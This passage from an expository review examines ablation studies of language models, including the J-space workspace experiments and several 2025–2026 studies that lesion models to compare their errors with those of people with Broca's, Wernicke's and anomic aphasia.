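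A broader ablation removed the ten most active directions at each token position over a range of layers, but spared directions for tokens that the model was about to write. Performance barely dropped on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment judgments and extracting answers from a passage. On translation, analogies and two-step reasoning questions, it fell well below that of a smaller Claude model. Answer length might explain part of the difference, since most of the tasks that held up need only a short answer. But performance on mathematics problems dropped less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, which is the opposite of what answer length would predict.

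A more controlled comparison used one Spanish passage for several tasks. After "Spanish" was swapped for "French" in the J-space, the model named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. So the same information reached the output by more than one route, and only some of the routes depended on the J-space. This selectivity is unusual because it applies to a way of using information rather than to a subject such as grammar or arithmetic.

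The ablation is imprecise because removing one feature's direction also weakens features whose directions overlap with it. Gurnee and colleagues removed a direction by setting the vector's projection onto it to zero. In the two-neuron example, removing feature 1's direction is the same as zeroing the first neuron, which also weakens features 2 and 3 by a quarter. Directions in a large model overlap much less, and Gurnee and colleagues removed random directions as a control. However, the directions that the model relies on may overlap more than random ones do.

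Removing a single direction can also understate its role. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested three other models, including Ouro, which runs the same layers several times. Removing the direction for a concept in the question left the answer unchanged in 61 to 72% of cases, and removing an unrelated word's direction never changed it. In Ouro, removing the concept's direction during the second loop alone had no effect, because later loops rebuilt it. When ten directions were removed, later loops could not fully rebuild them. This supports ablating directions in groups, though it does not show how to choose the groups.

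It is unclear whether the J-space is a part. Its ten strongest directions differ from position to position, so an experimenter who removes them erases the J-space's current contents but leaves the machinery that handles them. On Cummins's assembly line, the J-space would be less like a worker than like a standard crate that many workers can pack and open. Gurnee and colleagues do report that the model's weights favour this format. MLP blocks amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and some attention heads copy them between positions especially well. Zeroing the top 1% of such heads reduced the rate at which the model reported a concept planted in its activations from 54% to 9%, but changed its next-token prediction at only 5% of positions. Those heads are more like workers, and an experimenter can remove them.

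The boundaries of the J-space are approximate. The lens can identify only single-token concepts, it shows little in the first third of the layers, and the people who built it can't make sense of some of its readings. Gurnee and colleagues regard it as an incomplete picture of whatever workspace the model has.

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) contrast the J-space with the brain in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Global workspace theory, which Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop and Gurnee and colleagues borrowed, predicts special workspace cells with long connections, concentrated in the prefrontal cortex and other association regions. Damage to those cells could therefore impair the workspace directly. The J-space has no cells of its own, because its directions run through the same units that carry everything else.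 An experimenter can therefore empty it only by changing what the neurons represent together, while leaving every neuron in place.

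## Damaged language models compared with people who have aphasia

The most direct way to compare an ablation with a brain lesion is to test the damaged model as a clinician would test a patient. Researchers have mostly done this with aphasia, a loss of language ability caused by brain damage, usually from a stroke. People with Broca's aphasia speak slowly and with effort, in short phrases that lack many grammatical words, but understand speech relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense, and often have trouble understanding others. Other types include anomic aphasia, in which the main difficulty is finding words.

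Clinicians doubt that these types of aphasia are natural kinds, meaning categories that exist whether or not anyone defines them. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) cite clinical research on this point in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* and warn that patients with the same label can have very different symptoms. A model that fits the textbook description of Broca's aphasia may therefore resemble few actual patients.

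Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice made a similar comparison in 1991, for a reading disorder called deep dyslexia. People with this disorder may read "peach" as "apricot", and they also confuse words that look alike. Hinton and Shallice trained a small network to get from a word's letters to its meaning, then damaged it. The network made both kinds of error, and it did so wherever they damaged it, with few exceptions. A network can thus reproduce a patient's errors without the errors revealing which part is missing. (Plaut and Shallice's network, with its crossed deficits for concrete and abstract words, came out of the same line of work.)

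### Experts chosen for grammar or meaning

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, tried to produce Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who studied GPT-2 small.) Each of OLMoE's 16 layers has 64 experts, and a router sends each token to eight of them.

Wang and colleagues damaged each of the 1,024 experts in turn by overwriting its weights with random numbers. The router still sends tokens to a damaged expert, so the model receives noise in place of the expert's contribution. They preferred this to zeroing because injured brain tissue may remain active. However, the noise adds what Li and Janson call spoofing to the deletion of the expert's contribution.

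After each ablation, they tested the model on grammar and meaning. The grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, and the model is right if it gives that one the higher probability. The intact model was right 75.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For meaning, they correlated the model's ratings of how similar sentences are with human ratings, and the intact model scored 0.57.

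Damaging one expert at a time lowered the grammar score in 1,020 of 1,024 cases and the meaning score in 551. Damaging one particular expert in the first layer lowered both scores the most. Because damaging almost any expert lowered the grammar score, a "grammar expert" in this study is only one that ranked high by the size of the drop. Noise from the random weights may also have lowered the scores a little, whatever the expert normally does.

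Wang and colleagues then damaged the highest-ranked experts together, leaving out those that mattered most for both abilities. Damaging the top 10% of the grammar list reduced accuracy to 57.4%, and damaging the top 10% of the meaning list reduced the correlation to 0.11. But they report each damaged model's score only for the targeted ability, so these results don't show a dissociation between grammar and meaning.

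Their evidence for the two types of aphasia comes from comparing the models' answers with patients' speech. Asked how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, a patient with Broca's aphasia began "The the bread. Jams. Peanut butter." The model with damaged grammar experts wrote "make of a classic classic classic classic classic peanut butter and jelly sandwich". Both repeat words, but the patient still lists the ingredients, while the model writes "classic" five times. The other model wrote about "the process of a process", which at least resembles speech in Wernicke's aphasia in being fluent but empty.

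They also retrained the undamaged experts on everyday dialogues, which resembles a patient's recovery more closely than self-repair does. Grammar accuracy rose from 57.4% to 65.4%, and the meaning score from 0.09 to 0.21. When they instead trained the model on examples from the grammar test, it reached 98.9% on the held-out examples, far above the intact model, so it had probably learned the test rather than recovered what it had lost.

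### Components chosen from patients' speech

Most of the same team used a clinical test in a second study, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*. They compared OLMoE with OLMo, a dense model, in which the components were hidden units of the MLP blocks. To choose components, they trained one copy of each model on 313 samples of speech from people with Broca's aphasia and another on 63 samples from people with Wernicke's. They then scored every component:

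importance = Σ |gradient × weight|, summed over the component's weights and all training steps

A high score means that the component's weights strongly influenced how well the model fitted the patients' speech during training. A model without the component would not necessarily talk like those patients, because learning to imitate a style of speech and losing an ability are different changes and may involve different components.

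Wang and colleagues damaged up to 2% of the models' components, about 20 experts in OLMoE, and gave the models a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery. It tests spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. A person who scores below 93.8 counts as having aphasia. Damaging the chosen components lowered the score more than damaging the same number of random ones, and larger lesions did more harm. These results are good evidence that the method finds components that matter for language.

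The evidence that damaging the models produces two types of aphasia is much weaker. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so losing about one point was enough to make them "aphasic". The combined score measures severity, whereas clinicians distinguish the types by comparing fluency, comprehension and repetition. In OLMoE, damaging the Wernicke components lowered the score faster than damaging the Broca components, but this could be a difference in severity rather than type. In OLMo, the curves for the two kinds of damage converged.

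Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference between Broca and Wernicke damage with answers to the question "How are you today?" OLMoE answered only "Yes" after Broca damage, and OLMo answered "You are not an AI model" after Wernicke damage. These answers fit the two types of aphasia, but many other failures would too.

### One matrix at a time

Roll and colleagues tested the claims of the 2026 study and an earlier paper, *Emergent modularity in large language models* (2025), by damaging components they had not selected for any link to language. They studied five models with about a billion weights each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. In every transformer layer, they damaged each of seven weight matrices separately. Four are the attention block's query, key, value and output matrices. The other three belong to the MLP block, which in these models has two input matrices, called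 gate and up, and an output matrix, called down. They zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights in the chosen matrix.

Each damaged model answered 20 prompts, such as requests to describe a happy childhood memory or to repeat the word "catastrophe". Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the answers for 21 symptoms from a text-based aphasia test. This produced 112,426 scored outputs, including some repeats of the same condition.

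At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of outputs after MLP damage and 56.8% after attention damage. The kinds of symptom differed too. MLP damage led to more unclear meaning, stock phrases and wandering off the topic, while attention damage relatively often affected fluency and the forms of words. Roll and colleagues summarise the difference as a distance between the two sets of symptom rates:

distance = √(Σ (rate after MLP damage − rate after attention damage)²)

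The distance was 3.7 percentage points over all severities and 8.1 when whole matrices were zeroed. Of the 35 ways to divide seven matrices into groups of three and four, the division into MLP and attention gave the largest distance. But a classifier trained to recognise the damaged block from the symptoms was right only about 55% of the time on a model it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing.

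Part of this grouping follows from arithmetic. The MLP block applies a non-linear function to the gate matrix's result, multiplies that by the up matrix's result, and passes the product through the down matrix. Completely zeroing any of these three matrices makes the block's output zero, so all three deletions must have the same effect. Likewise, zeroing the value or the output matrix deletes the attention block, and zeroing the query or the key matrix spreads attention evenly. At full severity, the similarity of the matrices within each group is therefore not evidence of how training organised the model, although the difference between deleting an MLP block and deleting an attention block still is.

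Symptoms also varied with the depth of the damage. Those affecting meaning and grammar were most common after damage to the first half of the layers, and several grammatical ones peaked in the earliest layers. Symptoms affecting fluency and word forms peaked about 60% of the way through, and damage beyond about 70% had almost no effect. The peaks for word-form symptoms, such as calling a cutting tool a "kneec", are based on few cases, because each symptom appeared in only about 0.2% of outputs.

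In a small follow-up on Qwen2.5-7B, Roll and colleagues found that damaging a single transformer layer caused no detectable symptoms. Symptoms appeared only when they damaged several layers together, and damaging the gate matrices again did more harm than damaging the key matrices. This fits the finding that larger models can usually do without one middle layer. Ablating one matrix may therefore be too small a change to reveal specialisation in such a model.

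### The same symptoms in people

Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 samples of human speech in the same way, 1,000 from people with each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia. The next table covers only people telling stories and models writing connected text. Each figure is the average rate of the symptoms in that group.

| Symptoms affecting | People | Damaged models | Intact models |
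|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 18.3% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Grammar | 17.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Fluency | 15.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Word sounds or forms | 4.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Repetition, stock phrases and staying on topic | 14.2% | 33.4% | 32.3% |

The models differ greatly from the people, but the damaged models hardly differ from the intact ones. One reason is that the averages include mild damage and damage to late layers, which had little effect. Another is that the models always wrote the most probable next token, which tends to trap small models in loops. In a test on one Gemma model, the loops caused by gate damage disappeared when the model chose tokens partly at random, with a penalty for repetition. The high rate of repetition is therefore partly due to how the models generated text, not to which component was missing.

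Symptoms also combine differently in models than in people. In a smaller set of texts that speech-language pathologists had labelled, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only three did in models. None of the 255 model texts fitted the template of a classical type of aphasia. Only 50 of the 306 human texts did, which is another reason not to use the classical types as the standard.

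Damaged models show some resemblance to people with aphasia if we look only for the closest match. The next table uses cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of symptoms in two profiles and ignores their overall size. A model with every symptom at a tenth of a patient's level would score 1.

| Human group | Similarity to key damage | Similarity to gate damage |
|---|---|---|
| Anomic aphasia | 0.81 | 0.33 |
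| Broca's aphasia | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Wernicke's aphasia | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Conduction aphasia | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Transcortical motor aphasia | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| No aphasia | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Gate damage produces a profile nearest to Broca's aphasia, and key damage produces one nearest to anomic aphasia. The profile of key damage is also closer to that of people without aphasia than to that of people with Broca's. Only its match with anomic aphasia remained statistically significant after Roll and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. Reporting only the nearest type could mislead readers into thinking that gate damage causes Broca's aphasia and key damage causes anomic aphasia.

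The scoring adds some uncertainty. When another model, Gemma 4, rescored a sample, its scores also differed between key damage and MLP damage, but not on the same symptoms as Gemini's. One test doesn't rely on scoring. If damage made a model more like a person with aphasia, the model should assign aphasic speech a higher probability relative to healthy speech. In Gemma, the gap in probability between the two stayed almost the same after either key or gate damage, though Roll and colleagues tested only one layer and 50 texts from each group.

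### Matching individual patients

A clinician can also skip the types and compare a model with one patient at a time. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, did this with LLaVA 1.6, which can name pictures. They compared it with 278 people with aphasia on a standard test of 175 pictures. Instead of removing components, they added noise to the weights of one transformer layer at a time:

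w′ = w × (1 + ε)

Here ε is a random number with a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2. Even at 1.1, almost a fifth of the affected weights change sign, so the damage is severe. Yang and colleagues varied the layer, the share of units affected and the amount of noise, then sorted the responses into seven categories, such as correct answers, words with a related meaning and invented words. For 97.8% of the patients, some version of the model gave about as many responses as the patient did in at least six of the categories.

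The 97.8% figure comes from taking the best of 200,000 attempts per patient. The test against chance used only five attempts. In that test, the damaged model matched 34.9% of patients, compared with 25.8% for artificial profiles that kept the typical counts in each category but combined them at random. This suggests the damaged model has some of the right structure, but we can't tell how impressive 97.8% is without giving the artificial profiles 200,000 attempts too.

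When Yang and colleagues damaged only units that responded selectively during picture naming, the model matched patients about as well as when they damaged units from the whole layer. A good match is therefore weak evidence about which units perform the task.

A model can make as many errors of each kind as patients do, but on entirely different pictures. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients — and Where They Don't*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) therefore examined each picture separately, using data from 88 patients. They predicted that patients and the model, LLaVA, would make errors based on meaning on the same pictures. They didn't expect this for two kinds of error based on sound, because LLaVA works with tokens and has no stage that assembles the sounds of a word.

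The results mostly fit. Across pictures, the rates of correct answers from damaged models and people with aphasia had a correlation of 0.50, and their rates of errors with a related meaning had a correlation of 0.32. The correlation was only 0.11 for real words that sounded like the target but weren't related in meaning, and 0.08 for invented words unlike the target. However, the uncertainty ranges for 0.32 and 0.11 overlap, and the correlation for invented words that did sound like the target was 0.35. The pictures that were most difficult for both, such as a stethoscope, also have rare names. Rare words may be hard for any damaged system that has encountered them less often, whatever it is made of.

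### Why the studies disagree

Wang and colleagues chose experts by their effect on grammar or meaning in 2025, and by their role in fitting aphasic speech in 2026. These experts could be in any layer. Roll and colleagues damaged one matrix in one layer, without selecting it for its function. We should expect narrower deficits when components are selected by function, as with the sets of neurons that Han and colleagues selected. Roll and colleagues' results therefore don't rule out that damaging some set of components scattered over many layers would produce something much closer to Broca's aphasia.

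The studies also differ in how they assess the output. Wang and colleagues looked for features that damaged models share with a type of patient, and found some. Roll and colleagues also counted symptoms that patients have and models lack, and the reverse. A model that only repeats words could pass the first test and fail the second. The second is a better test of whether a model reproduces a type of aphasia, but it requires the comparison with intact models.

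Wang and colleagues could separate the two explanations by damaging increasing numbers of random experts until the overall score was as low as after Broca damage, and again until it was as low as after Wernicke damage. If models with equally low scores still made different kinds of error, the type of deficit would depend on which experts were damaged. Scoring every symptom before and after the damage would then show how much of each patient's profile the model reproduces.

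### What a match or a mismatch would mean

Even a close match in errors would not show that a model and a brain have corresponding parts, because the task itself may make those errors likely. A person or a model that has lost some information about a dog is more likely to call it a cat than a bridge, regardless of how each stores that information. In Hinton and Shallice's network, damage to very different parts produced much the same pattern of errors.

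Roll and colleagues think aphasic symptoms reflect how the human brain happens to be organised, because the damaged models did not show them in combinations similar to those of patients. If the symptoms followed from the structure of language itself, they argue, any damaged language system should show similar combinations. This is plausible, but the models also differ from patients in ways unrelated to how language is organised. The models don't move a tongue or lips, so they can't produce the effortful speech of Broca's aphasia, and a scorer has to infer "halting" speech from text. They also learned from far more text than any person reads. Many of the damaged models had few symptoms beyond those of the intact ones, so they may not have been damaged enough.

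A mismatch is more informative when researchers predict it from a known difference, as Yang and colleagues did for sound-based errors. They could test their explanation on a model that learns from speech and has to produce the sounds of words. If that model made sound-based errors on the same pictures as patients, the missing stage would be a good explanation for why LLaVA did not.

If a damaged language model's errors differ from those of people with aphasia, the mismatch weakens the comparison with the brain but does not show that the model's parts lack distinct functions. Attention and MLP blocks can contribute differently to a transformer even though the brain has no such separate blocks. Identifying those contributions requires tests that isolate a transformer's operations, which clinical tests for stroke patients were not designed to do.
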